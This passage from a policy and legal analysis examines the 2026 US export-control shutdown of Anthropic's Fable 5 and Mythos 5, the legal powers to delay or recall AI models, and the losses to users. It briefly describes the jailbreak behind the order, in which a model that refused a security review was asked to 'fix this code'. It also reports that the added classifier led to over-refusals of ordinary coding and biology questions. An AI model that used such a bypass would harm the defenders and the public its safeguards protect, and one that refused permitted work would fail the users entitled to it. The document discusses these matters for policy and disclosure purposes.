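A second worry fits those features better. *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) cites a person familiar with the matter who said that officials acted partly because they suspected a China-linked group had accessed Mythos. According to a Washington Post report summarised by Herrera and Nolan, the administration had approved a list of 111 organisations for access to Mythos, and Anthropic later told officials that it had added about 50 more. One of these was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials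 suspected of ties to China. Other reports named SK Telecom, which said there was no basis for linking it with China. A source close to Anthropic said the lab quickly cut off a global telecommunications firm when the government asked.

The White House told Axios that it had first threatened Anthropic with export controls over this case, a couple of weeks before the Fable 5 order. According to the Post, the NSA was pushing for emergency controls before Fable 5 came out. Amazon's report therefore reached officials who already distrusted Anthropic and had considered such controls. That helps explain how they went from a phone call to a worldwide shutdown in about a day, and why Amodei's technical arguments made little difference.

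### What Anthropic gave to get its models back

Anthropic had to add the classifier that it says blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. In the rest, it says, the model may provide information too vague to help an attacker. No outside test of the 99% figure is public. The figure covers only that technique, so it doesn't show how well Fable 5 resists jailbreaks that haven't been reported.

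The extra protection meant more false alarms for ordinary programmers. Anthropic doesn't give a rate for these, so they can't be weighed against the added protection. Within days, some users complained that Fable 5 had become worse, with tighter limits on coding tasks and refusals of basic biology questions, according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*. A classifier built for cybersecurity doesn't easily explain the biology refusals, and Fable 5 had restricted some biological queries since its launch.

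Anthropic also opened a channel for researchers to report cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5, and began setting up a team to watch the main reporting channels around the clock. According to AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, researchers who use the channel aren't paid but don't have to sign a confidentiality agreement. They can publish once they agree the timing with Anthropic, and can warn other developers about the same jailbreak. Most AI companies exclude jailbreaks from such programmes.

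The commitments to the government may matter for longer. The two public accounts of them are Anthropic's post of 30 June and press reports of Lutnick's letter of the same day. The accounts overlap on cooperation over future models and reporting misuse, but differ in detail and tone.

Anthropic offers "designated government partners" more early access to new models and their safeguards, so that they can test both before a broad release. This applies to models that materially advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security. The company will assign technical staff to work alongside the government's testers, tell officials quickly about significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, and share its new safeguards for testing. It also promises dedicated teams and computing power for joint research, and help with a voluntary industry-wide standard. The company was already doing some of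 this work.

The letter is less specific. According to DW, Anthropic agreed to detect and address security risks proactively, cooperate on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models, and report malicious activity to the government. The reported terms don't include the staff or the computing power. They also don't limit cooperation to models that advance the frontier, which could matter if Anthropic and the government disagree about whether a new model does.

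The clearest difference is that Anthropic doesn't mention in its post that the government could restrict the models again. Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman, who saw the letter for Reuters, quote a passage in which the department reserves the right to reconsider "the necessity of reimposing a license requirement" if circumstances change or if Anthropic breaks its commitments. A customer who read only the post would think that the company had volunteered for closer cooperation.

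Lutnick's public explanation was even vaguer. According to Fortune (2026), he wrote on X that the government had worked with Anthropic to ensure that Fable had "alignment" with US interests. Engineers can't test for such alignment, though they can test whether a classifier blocks a technique.

### A scale for jailbreaks

Anthropic concluded from the episode that developers and governments need a common way to describe how bad a jailbreak is. At the start of July it published a draft scale called Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS), developed with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. The scale runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below.

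An assessor scores the jailbreak on four criteria and adds the scores to get a provisional level. The assessor can then raise the level, for example because there is no quick fix, but can't lower it. If the jailbreak gives an attacker nothing beyond existing tools, the assessor stops scoring and rates it CJS-0. The table applies the criteria to the public facts about Fable 5. The last column is an illustration, not a rating by Anthropic or the government.

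| Criterion | What raises the score | Public facts about the Fable 5 bypass | Illustrative score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | The attacker can do more than existing tools allow | Anthropic says weaker models matched every result; the government's tests are unpublished | Zero if Anthropic is right |
| Breadth | The technique works on many targets or types of attack | It exposed several vulnerabilities, with exploit code for one | Probably low |
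| Ease of use in an attack | The attacker needs little effort or skill with AI models | Anthropic called the bypass relatively simple; nobody has reported a real attack | Medium or high |
| Discoverability | The technique is public or easy to find | Amazon's paper is not public, but Anthropic outlined the technique on 12 June | High after that date |

On Anthropic's evidence, the bypass is a CJS-0, regardless of how simple or well known it was. If the government's tests showed that it unlocked capabilities other models lack, the rating could be high, and the simplicity that Anthropic stressed in its defence would help raise it. The rating therefore depends on the comparison with other models, which the two sides never settled in public.

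That comparison also changes over time. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a flaw disclosed in December 2021 in widely used software. A jailbreak that made a model find Log4Shell at that time would have been serious. Today every vulnerability scanner detects the flaw, so the same jailbreak would score zero. The most advanced developer will therefore tend to have the most serious jailbreaks, and the severity of those jailbreaks will fall as competitors catch up.

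The override rule suits Anthropic because it turns the company's main argument from June into a reason to stop scoring. The rule is still defensible, since blocking something that is freely available elsewhere protects nobody. But the result is only as reliable as whoever runs the comparison, and a developer has an interest in finding that other models can do the same.

CNAS proposed a different set of four criteria a few days earlier. Two resemble Anthropic's: the range of requests a jailbreak works on and how many people can reproduce it. A third is how dangerous the unlocked content is. The fourth, which Anthropic's draft lacks, is whether the jailbreak keeps working through a long conversation or a long task the model carries out by itself. This addition is useful because a real cyberattack takes many steps. CNAS also wants the government to do the scoring, with CAISI and the NSA reproducing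 each jailbreak and testing it on other companies' models.

No other developer or government agency appears to have adopted Anthropic's scale for rating jailbreaks. *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) reported the draft on 3 July, and Anthropic's page still called it an early draft on 22 November. Even if others had adopted it, the scale would have settled only part of the June dispute. Anthropic promises to start deploying protections immediately for the most severe jailbreaks, but the draft doesn't specify a level at which a company should take a model offline.

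### The off switch and the conditions for restarting

The government could not switch Fable 5 off itself. Officials had to ask Anthropic to do it, then order it to, and then wait until the company's engineers did so that night. The models have since returned, and Anthropic can still withdraw either one at any time.

The developer lost the final say on when its safeguards were good enough. Before 12 June, it had outsiders test them and then decided itself to launch. During the next 18 days, government testers judged each round of fixes, and officials approved which organisations could have Mythos 5 again. Perez (2026), in *The Law of Stop*, describes the return as "sequenced and conditioned on evidence", and notes that existing rules on stopping AI systems almost entirely neglect this stage.

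Some of that influence outlasted the order. Lutnick announced on 30 June that neither model needed an export licence any longer, Fox Business reported in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Yet according to the Atlantic Council, another Washington think tank, his letter confined Mythos 5 to approved US organisations, and Anthropic wrote that it was still coordinating with the government over its other Glasswing partners in the US and abroad. With the licence requirement gone, those partners were waiting because of an agreement between Anthropic and the government that neither had published in full. The government can also bring the requirement back if "circumstances change", even if Anthropic has done nothing wrong.

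The Atlantic Council objects that a privately negotiated deal leaves no clear guidance for the next company. OpenAI was already in that position. It was in daily technical talks with the government about GPT-5.6 while Anthropic's models were coming back online, and a source told Axios that OpenAI had no insight into Anthropic's discussions.

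## What law allows a government to delay, restrict or recall a model?

The letter that took Fable 5 offline on 12 June relied on export control law, which Congress wrote mainly for goods and technical know-how. Perez points out that the United States has no federal law on stopping an AI system, and such laws are rare elsewhere. He surveyed 40 legal instruments on AI from the United States, Europe, China, South Korea and Vietnam. Only seven contained binding requirements about stopping a system, and none fully explained when it could restart.

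### Export controls on software and people

The Commerce Department's power to control exports comes from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) applies the Act through the Export Administration Regulations, which cover civilian goods, software and technical information that a foreign army or spy agency might also use. Anyone who knowingly exports without a required licence risks up to 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine for each violation.

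Export regulations treat the release of controlled technology or source code to someone in the United States who is neither a citizen nor a permanent resident as an export to that person's home country. Lawyers call this a "deemed export". If a Canadian engineer on a work visa opens a controlled file in San Francisco, the file has legally been exported to Canada. This is why the June order could apply inside Anthropic's own offices. It could also apply to Anthropic's customers. The law firm Greenberg Traurig warned that a company might make a deemed export itself if its software passed a foreign employee's request to one of the restricted models.

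BIS normally controls an item by adding it to a public list, which binds every exporter. The Biden administration wrote a rule that would have added model weights to the list, but the Commerce Department announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule. As a result, no entry on the list covered Fable 5 a year later.

BIS can also notify a single company by letter that it now needs a licence for particular exports. These "is informed" letters take effect immediately, without a public rule or comment period. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) explains that BIS has used them fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese buyers, often before issuing a broader public rule. Nvidia received such letters as recently as 2025 (Mondaq, 2026). BIS had never before used one so broadly, against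 every foreign national in every country.

A letter lets officials act quickly and on information they don't want to publish, but it binds only the company that receives it. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, wrote that the government reportedly had no plans for similar controls on other models with comparable cyber abilities. Competitors could keep selling those models, but they had no published standard for judging whether they might face the same restrictions.

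### What the June letter relied on

The government never published the letter or publicly explained its legal basis, and in October Perez still described that basis as unstated. However, Bloomberg published the letter on 16 June, according to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, so outsiders know which provisions Lutnick cited.

One possible legal basis is section 744.22 of the regulations, which covers military intelligence users in a defined set of countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. BIS can require a licence if it sees an unacceptable risk that an item will reach those users. Harvard Law Review finds this an odd basis for an order that covered all foreign nationals, and notes that Lutnick didn't specify which military intelligence uses the models made possible. Commerce could reply that a customer in Brazil or Germany might pass a model's answers on to one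 of the listed countries. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that the 26 June letter partly restoring Mythos 5 mentioned the department's evaluation of "diversion risks", which fits this theory. But a customer anywhere can pass on almost any product, so the same argument would justify a worldwide ban on nearly anything.

The other provision, section 4817(b)(1) of Title 50 of the US Code, allows interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security. It helps Commerce because one of its examples of an interim control is informing a person that a licence is required. But Congress also set up a process, involving several agencies and public comment, for identifying which technologies count as emerging. On 18 June, two Democrats and two Republicans in the House asked Lutnick whether his department had followed the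 required process and, if not, why it thought it could skip it. In their letter, published by the Office of Rep. Liccardo as *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026), they also asked what evidence the department had, whether other public models had the same abilities, and who could decide to restore access.

S&P Global (2026) reported that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee in July that no interagency review had taken place and none was required. He may be right if the military intelligence rule could support the order by itself. If the order also needed the emerging technology provision, his answer makes the order more vulnerable, because he conceded that the department skipped the review the four members had asked about.

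### Does a prompt export the model?

Even if Commerce could control Fable 5 and Mythos 5, it still had to show that using them over the internet was an export. Rozenshtein distinguishes three things an order might cover: the weights, the model's dangerous answers, and any access to the running model.

Export controls apply most clearly to a model's weights, which are a technical item that someone could copy and take abroad. A cloud host that ran a copy in a foreign data centre would be exporting it in the ordinary sense. But ordinary users never receive the weights, so a control on the weights alone would mainly affect the developer's foreign staff. Rozenshtein points out that those staff might include the researchers needed to fix the safeguards.

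The model's answers are a harder case, because the regulations define "technology" as information necessary to develop, produce or use a controlled item, and working instructions for a cyberattack tool could qualify. The user clearly receives the answers, so this theory doesn't depend on whether the user also receives the model. However, Lutnick's order named the two models and did not mention particular answers or the controlled items they would help someone build. It also blocked harmless requests, such as help with a spreadsheet. To justify that, Commerce would have to argue that Anthropic's filters were too weak to separate the dangerous answers from the rest, which was in dispute.

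The broadest theory is that giving someone access to a model counts as releasing it. Bloomberg Government's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) describes the order as stretching laws about technology transfers to cover mere use. Harvard Law Review argues against this theory using BIS's own rules. In 2016 the bureau explained that potential access to technology isn't a release, because it reveals nothing. BIS has also treated cloud computing as a service outside the regulations. A Fable 5 user, like a cloud customer, sends a request and gets a result without seeing how the system works.

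Commerce's best response is distillation, in which a laboratory trains on a model's answers and obtains some of the technology without seeing the weights. Anthropic has accused Chinese companies of doing this. The Harvard Law Review compares distillation to reverse engineering ordinary software. An engineer can, with a lot of effort, work backwards from a finished program to something like its source code, yet the rule on deemed exports still leaves finished programs out. By the same logic, the possibility of distillation wouldn't turn every prompt into a release.

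The comparison is good but imperfect. Distillation might transfer a frontier model's abilities faster and more cheaply than reverse engineering recovers source code, and a court could decide that this difference matters. Even then, the difference would justify acting against accounts that send suspiciously many questions more readily than banning a tourist who asks one.

In January the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to foreigners who use controlled American technology remotely. Rozenshtein takes this as a sign that existing law didn't clearly cover remote use. It is only modest evidence, because legislators sometimes pass a bill to confirm a power that an agency already claims.

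Anthropic might also have invoked an exception for software that is already widely disseminated. But it is hard to claim that the company has disseminated the model to users while also making its better argument, that they never receive it.

The emergency powers act behind the Treasury's sanctions on Russia might have avoided some of these problems. It reaches many kinds of transaction, and the sanctions already cover certain cloud services. But the act has its own exception for "informational materials" and gives the Treasury no close equivalent of the letter to a single company. Harvard Law Review concludes that no single regime squarely supports what the government did. Rozenshtein had called the legal framework at least plausible on its face, but he wrote before Bloomberg published the letter, and the citations in it made the government's position look weaker.

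### Taking the government to court

A company that thinks a federal agency has acted unreasonably normally sues under the Administrative Procedure Act, arguing that the agency ignored evidence, gave no proper reasons or skipped a required step. The Export Control Reform Act blocks most such suits because it exempts the department's export decisions from the usual rules on rulemaking and judicial review. An affected company can ask the Under Secretary who heads BIS to reconsider a decision, but in June that would have meant asking him to review a letter from his superior.

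A company can still claim that the Commerce Department went beyond what Congress authorised, but such claims are very hard to win when Congress has excluded ordinary review. In 2022 the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, rejected a challenge by the Chinese textile company Changji Esquel to export restrictions because the company couldn't identify a clear and mandatory limit that the department had broken. It might therefore not have been enough for Anthropic to argue that counting remote access as a "release" strains the word, because it would have had to show that this reading was plainly forbidden.

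Anthropic cooperated with the government instead of suing, and it had its models back in less than three weeks, probably sooner than a lawsuit could have restored them.

Legion, an American customer of Anthropic that makes software for litigators, sued the US government in Washington on 23 June. Business Standard's *AI startup sues US over export curbs on Anthropic's advanced models* reports that some of Legion's developers are Canadians working from Canada, and that the company called the harm "immediate, irreparable and existential". Legion claimed a contractual right to use Fable 5 and argued that the order exceeded the Export Control Reform Act and the emergency powers act, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5 ban* (2026). It also raised the exception for informational materials.

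Legion dropped the case after the government lifted the order, Sawicki (2026) reported on 7 July in *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted*. No court ruled on any of Legion's arguments. Short orders are hard to test in court because a model can be back online before a judge has read the briefs. The government can then issue such orders again without having resolved the company's doubts about its power to do so.

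### Notice, reasons and a chance to reply

A law that excludes ordinary court review doesn't normally prevent a claim under the Constitution. The Fifth Amendment requires "due process" before the government takes away someone's property or liberty, which usually means telling them why and letting them respond. National security can justify withholding classified evidence, but it doesn't remove that duty completely. In 2014 the D.C. Circuit held that Ralls, a Chinese-owned company ordered to sell its American wind farm projects on security grounds, should have seen the unclassified evidence and had a chance to rebut it.

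According to News Times, Lutnick's letter set out how to apply for a licence but didn't explain the restrictions, so Anthropic could have relied on Ralls. The government would have answered that nobody has a right to export, and that officials had spoken to Amodei several times that day. A developer's claim is stronger after launch, when it has customers and contracts to lose. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) advises lawmakers to define exactly what a developer is entitled to and when the entitlement begins. Without such a definition, delaying a model may be legally safer for the government than recalling it.

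Two later rulings show how far judges can differ, though neither concerns the release of a model. Both came from Anthropic's separate fight over the Pentagon's "supply chain risk" label. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin in California ruled that the broad measures against the company were illegal. FedScoop's *Trump administration attempts to punish, ban Anthropic were unlawful, judge rules* reports that she found the government had retaliated against the company for its speech and failed to give the notice that due process requires. She also thought the government's talks about using Mythos in sensitive work were inconsistent with a real fear of sabotage.

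Four weeks later, a divided D.C. Circuit panel ruled the other way in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), which concerned a narrower exclusion of Anthropic's Claude models from the Pentagon's supply chain under a 2018 procurement law. According to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*, the majority rejected the due process claim because the Pentagon had promptly told the company its reasons and let it contest them. It rejected the speech claim because it thought the Pentagon had acted over a contract term, not Anthropic's views on policy. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, warning that contractors would now have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk being labelled a threat. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to rehear the case.

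Even the ruling that favoured the government helps developers on one point. The majority rejected the due process claim because Anthropic had received an explanation and a chance to answer it. An unexplained letter that takes effect within minutes would be harder to defend on those grounds, unless the government persuaded a court that the danger was too urgent to wait.

### Is a model speech?

A developer could also argue that an order to withhold a model violates the First Amendment's protection of speech. American courts are especially hostile to prior restraints, which are orders that forbid speech before it happens. Mark and Scher describe two kinds. A "classic" prior restraint bans particular speech outright, and the government must show a direct, immediate and irreparable threat to justify it. An administrative prior restraint makes speakers get permission first, and courts can uphold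 it if the procedure is fair. The Supreme Court set the standard for a fair procedure in *Freedman v. Maryland*, a 1965 case about film censorship. The censor may hold a film only briefly, a court must decide quickly, and the censor must prove that the film can be banned.

The June order would probably fail that test because it ran "until further notice" and Anthropic had to apply for permission without being told the criteria for approval. It is harder to say whether the test applies to a model at all.

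The argument that the First Amendment limits government control of AI models draws on the case of Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician who wrote an encryption program in the 1990s and wanted to publish it. The government required an export licence, so he sued. In 1996 a federal district court agreed that his source code was speech, since programmers use code to explain ideas to each other. A model's developers also make choices about what it should express, for example when they train it to refuse some requests and answer others politely. Its users have an interest too, because they write with its help and read what it produces. Mark and Scher think the First Amendment probably protects text that people create with a language model, although the model itself has no rights. On this view, closing a model restricts speech much as closing a printing press does.

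The best reply is that the government was restricting what the model does, not what it expresses. People don't read a file of weights for its ideas. In Bernstein's case, the Ninth Circuit distinguished source code from object code, which only a machine reads, and Mark and Scher conclude that the First Amendment probably protects algorithms but not weights. Officials in June were worried about working attacks on computers, not about opinions. In January 2025 the Supreme Court upheld a law that would ban TikTok unless its Chinese owner sold it, even though 170 million Americans used it to speak and listen, because the justices accepted that the government's concern over data collection was unrelated to the content of the videos.

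The TikTok ruling doesn't settle the matter. Congress passed the TikTok law after long deliberation, whereas a cabinet secretary issued the June order in an afternoon. A model's function is also harder to separate from its content than TikTok's was. A classifier flags an answer as dangerous because of what it contains, so a rule based on dangerous answers depends partly on content.

No court has decided whether the weights of a frontier model are speech, whether a hosted service is, or whether requiring a licence for either would be a prior restraint. The Ninth Circuit's opinion in Bernstein's case is not binding. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida, in a lawsuit over a teenager's death, said she was not prepared at that stage to treat a chatbot's output as speech. Mark and Scher expect courts to allow a system for approving releases if it has proper procedures, but they think Congress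 would have to create it.

Even without winning this argument, a company can use the First Amendment by claiming that officials used an otherwise valid power to punish its views, as Anthropic did before Judge Lin. Just Security noted speculation in June that the government had singled Anthropic out. That is harder to prove because the order was quickly lifted and OpenAI's next model was also limited. Londono (2026), in *We’re Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?*, argues more broadly that the power to sanction AI companies has few clear limits and so puts protected expression at risk.

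### What the states can do

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on frontier models, but none appears to let an official switch a model off. Perez describes state AI laws as imposing duties to report, assess and disclose, but not granting powers to interrupt a system.

The other laws are modeled on California's SB 53, which has been in force since January 2026. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) explains that SB 53 lets companies design their own risk management and gives public bodies ways to check their claims. The largest developers must publish a safety framework and follow it, publish a report when they launch a new frontier model, and tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. The attorney general can seek fines of up to $1 million per violation.

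Because developers must follow their own frameworks, the state has some indirect influence over releases. If a framework rules out deployment without certain safeguards and the developer deploys anyway, the attorney general can sue. But the developer writes the framework and can change it, provided it publishes the new version with its reasons, so a company that wants more freedom to launch can promise less. A $1 million fine is also small compared with the revenue from a frontier model.

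New York came closer to giving the state power over releases. The version of the RAISE Act that its legislature passed in 2025 would have prohibited developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The amended Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, instead requires disclosure, as California's law does. Illinois's SB 315 takes a similar approach. To get a dangerous model taken down, a state official would probably have to ask a court for an injunction under an older law, such as a consumer protection law. The reports these laws require could provide some of the evidence.

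### The European Union's route to a recall

The EU's AI Act explicitly gives the European Commission power over general-purpose models. Its strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training used more than 10²⁵ calculations. Providers must test these models, reduce the risks they pose across the EU, protect them from theft and report serious incidents, but don't need approval before launching them. The Commission supervises providers through its AI Office, and several articles of the Act allow it to take progressively stronger action.

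Under Article 90 of the EU AI Act, a panel of independent scientists can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level. The alert must give facts and reasons. It doesn't restrict the model, but it can prompt an investigation. The Commission can also open one without an alert.

Article 91 of the EU AI Act lets the Commission demand documents and information from the provider, with a deadline and a stated reason. Under Article 92, the AI Office can test the model if the answers are insufficient to judge compliance or if it wants to investigate a systemic risk. The Commission can require access through an API or other technical means, including access to the source code, and can appoint outside experts. American testers at CAISI need the developer's agreement to get the same access.

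Under Article 93, the Commission may request that a provider comply with its duties, reduce a risk, restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. Before the Commission can request that a provider reduce a risk, an evaluation must have raised a "serious and substantiated concern". The clause on restriction, withdrawal and recall has no such condition, and requires only that the measure be "necessary and appropriate". A provider could argue that the Commission can't take the harsher step on weaker evidence than the milder one. The Commission could reply that the drafters left the condition out so that it could act in an emergency.

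Under Article 101, a provider that intentionally or negligently fails to comply with the Commission's request can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a developer with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum would be €600 million. The Commission can't shut down the servers itself, so a provider could in theory refuse, keep selling and fight the fine. The request would apply only to the EU market, so a developer could continue elsewhere. Blocking a region is much easier than checking each user's nationality, although people can disguise their location.

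The provider has clearer rights than Anthropic had in June. Article 94 applies the procedural protections of the EU's product safety rules. The Commission must state the exact grounds for a measure, tell the provider how to challenge it, and normally give the provider at least ten working days to respond before acting. In an urgent case it can act first, but must then hear the provider as soon as possible and promptly review its decision. The provider can challenge a binding decision before the EU's General Court, which can cancel, reduce or increase a fine.

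A provider can also offer commitments during a "structured dialogue" with the AI Office. If the commitments address the risk, the Commission can make them binding and close the case. Anthropic did something similar to get its models back, but under the Act the binding terms would be in a formal decision that a court could review. But Article 93 doesn't specify what a provider must show to bring a recalled model back, or how quickly the Commission must answer.

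These powers and the fines have applied since 2 August 2026. Providers whose models were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, but this extension doesn't cover models launched in 2026, such as Fable 5 and GPT-5.6. No restriction or recall under Article 93 appears to have become public by early December. The Commission may have taken earlier steps, such as requesting information or beginning a dialogue, without announcing them.

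### Italy in 2023 and China's filing rule

Italy had already used data protection law, which isn't specific to AI, to force a chatbot offline in the country. On 30 March 2023 its data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy. The authority objected that OpenAI had no legal basis for collecting so much personal data to train ChatGPT, didn't inform the people concerned and had no way to keep children off the service. The provisional order took effect immediately, and OpenAI blocked users in Italy because it couldn't run the service without processing their data.

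In April the authority published the conditions for lifting the order, including a clear privacy notice, a way for people to object to the use of their data, and an age check. OpenAI met enough of them to return on 28 April. The interruption lasted about four weeks, longer than Fable 5's, but the conditions for ending it were public. The law suited a complaint about personal data, but it would be a poor tool against a model that helps attackers write malicious code, because that may involve no personal data.

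China checks models before they reach the public. Under rules in force since August 2023, a company that offers generative AI capable of influencing public opinion or mobilising people must complete a security assessment and file with the authorities. In practice, the Cyberspace Administration of China expects developers to test the model against its content rules and register it before a public launch. The rules don't cover research or internal use that never reaches the public. Officials can delay a launch by not accepting the filing, so the developer has to persuade them to allow it, whereas in June the American government had to find a legal reason to make Anthropic stop. But the Chinese review concentrates on illegal and politically sensitive content, so registration is not evidence that a model is free of the risks that worried the American government.

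| Authority | Trigger | Available measures | Reasons owed | Appeal | Rule for restoration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US export control letter | Risk of military intelligence use in certain countries; interim control of an emerging technology | Licence requirement for exports and foreign nationals; fines and prison for violations | The June letter gave none; due process may require some | Reconsideration by BIS; narrow claims in court | None published; the department decides |
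| State frontier laws, as in California's SB 53 | Failure to publish, report or follow the company's own framework | Fines, but no power to stop a model | The state must prove the violation in court | State courts | None needed |
| EU AI Act, Article 93 | Breach of duties or systemic risk; a recall must be "necessary and appropriate" | Mitigation, restriction, withdrawal or recall; fines up to 3% of turnover | Exact grounds, normally with ten working days to respond | EU courts | Binding commitments can close a case; no test for a recalled model |
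| EU data protection law, as in Italy | Unlawful use of personal data | Temporary or permanent ban on processing; fines | Written reasons | National courts | The authority sets conditions; Italy published them |
| China's generative AI rules | Public launch of a service that can influence opinion | Assessment and filing before launch; orders to correct or suspend a service | Depends on general administrative law | Administrative review or a lawsuit | Correction to the regulator's satisfaction |

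## What do users lose when a model is delayed or withdrawn, and what can they do?

When a government restricts a model, it owes legal duties mostly to the developer. The EU's AI Act, for example, normally lets the provider respond before the Commission acts, but gives the provider's customers no comparable right. *Anthropic’s Mythos-Class Fable Shutdown Raises Questions About Sovereignty and AI Continuity* (Willing, 2026) quotes Nadia Kadhim of Aithos, a European non-profit, as saying that necessary services could stop "without proper notice, the right to information or the right to appeal".

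When a model is delayed, users keep the tools they already have but miss an improvement, a loss that is hard to measure. A withdrawal interrupts work they have already started.

### Interrupted work in June 2026

GitHub offers its customers several developers' models through Copilot, its assistant for programmers. On the day of the order, GitHub (2026) suspended Fable 5 throughout Copilot and apologised for the disruption. Copilot's users could still use all other Claude models, including Opus 4.8. Anthropic also asked Amazon Web Services to revoke access to Fable 5 in every region, according to a Reuters report cited in The Indian Express' *You might not be able to use Anthropic’s Fable 5. Here’s why*.

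O'Reilly, a technical publisher, gives the most detailed account of the switch. Gene Kim, who writes books about running software systems, was using Fable 5 for two roles in a project that required judgement. Both switched to Opus 4.8 in the middle of a conversation. Kim declared a highest-severity incident, took central control of the project and shut down five timers. *UK founder loses access to Anthropic's Fable 5 mid-project*, by Cheong and Applegate, reports a similar interruption in Britain. Legion, the legal software company that sued over the order, had developers in Canada whom the order would have excluded even if Anthropic had kept the model available to Americans.

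Individual subscribers lost less work, but some had paid specifically for Fable 5, which their plans included only until 23 June. VTC News' *Người dùng Claude Fable 5 chật vật đòi tiền từ Anthropic*, a Vietnamese report based on users' posts, says Anthropic offered partial refunds to people who had bought or upgraded a plan between 9 and 14 June. Some Americans complained that they received nothing. Customers in the EU had more success because consumer law there lets them cancel a digital service within 14 days. Anthropic's *Request a refund for a paid Claude plan* confirms that period for the European Economic Area and the UK, and says the refund depends on how much the customer has used the plan.

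When Fable 5 returned on 1 July, Anthropic included it in these plans for only one more week and capped its use at half of a subscriber's weekly limit. Rambler's *Пользователи оказались недовольны возвращением ИИ Fable 5* (2026) describes complaints on Reddit that the company had promised two weeks and delivered about ten days. Hours before the new deadline, Anthropic extended it to 12 July, according to Android Authority's *Claude Fable 5 promotion extended after backlash over early cutoff* (2026). Subscribers ended up with about 15 days of access, mostly at the reduced limit.

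The organisations using Mythos 5 to find flaws in their own software had to wait at least two weeks, and Anthropic's foreign partners waited longer. They probably still had a powerful model, because Anthropic said its other models were unaffected, and those should have included the older Mythos Preview. Defenders who relied on Fable 5 also got back a model that refused more of their requests. Forrester's *Total Recall* explains that the bypass behind the order was to ask the model to "fix this code" after it had refused to review the code for security issues. Defenders routinely fix insecure code, so a classifier trained to block this technique will also block some of their legitimate requests.

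The order showed customers and governments outside the United States that a foreign government could withdraw a product they had bought. Alistair Carns, a British MP and former armed forces minister, wrote that British hospitals had been piloting the model. In the post, as Willing quotes it, he names no hospital and describes no effect on patients. The model was three days old, so it is unlikely to have been essential to anyone's treatment.

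These accounts show that the withdrawal interrupted real work, but none gives a total for lost hours, revenue or refunds. Anthropic said it had deployed Fable 5 to "hundreds of millions of people", but that probably counts everyone who could have used the model, and the company did not say how many used it in the three days. The accounts also come mostly from programmers and founders, who adopt new models early and write about them, so they may miss less publicized losses inside large companies.

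### Checking who is a foreign national

To keep Fable 5 available to Americans, Anthropic would have needed to know which users were American. An IP address shows roughly where a request comes from, but it can't distinguish a French engineer in Boston from an American colleague at the next desk, and neither can a billing address. The company would have had to ask each user for a passport or similar document and check that it belonged to the person using the account.

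Requests sent through the API are harder to screen, because the developer sees only a customer's software. A bank whose staff use Claude through an internal tool would have to check its own employees and block the ineligible ones. Some checks would also have to be in place before any order arrives. If a developer starts collecting passports only after the order takes effect, it has to lock everyone out while it checks them, including users who are eligible.

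The Indian Express reported that Dean Ball, the former Trump adviser, thought the June order might require users to prove their citizenship. The law firm Steptoe noted that global firms might have to decide which tools each lawyer could use by citizenship instead of role. Reza Rezvani (2026), a programmer, writes in *Fable 5 / Anthropic and US Gorvernment* that the order sorted builders by passport, and that he recognised the reflex at once after forty years of having to justify that he belonged.

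Identity checks would also add to the personal data that developers hold. Anthropic already keeps Fable 5 prompts and answers for up to 30 days to detect misuse, and these records would be even more sensitive if each prompt were linked to a passport. No prompts or answers are kept for the other Claude models in Copilot. GitHub left Fable 5 off by default for businesses, and administrators had to accept the retention before anyone in the business could use the model. In September, GitHub (2026) announced that the next version, Fable 5.1, still required retention by default but that some large customers could get an exemption. Anthropic conceded that retention had "real costs for us with customers".

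Checks can also wrongly reject eligible people. At a hypothetical error rate of 1%, a service with 10 million eligible American users would lock out 100,000 of them. People without a current passport would struggle most. A general shutdown avoids these problems but cuts off every eligible user. It may still be the better choice in a short emergency, since documents collected for a two-week restriction could stay on file for years. If the restriction lasts months, the harm from excluding everyone grows, while most of the burden of checking users comes at the start.

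Officials approved organisations instead of individuals for Mythos 5. This approach saves the developer from having to collect millions of passports, but it isn't practical for a product that anyone can buy.

### Preparing for a model to disappear

Deployers usually get a warning when a developer or platform retires an old model. On 31 July, GitHub (2026) announced that it would remove six models from Copilot on 1 September, and listed a replacement for each. Deployers had 32 days to try the replacements on their own work. In June, they had no such period and could use only the preparations they had already made.

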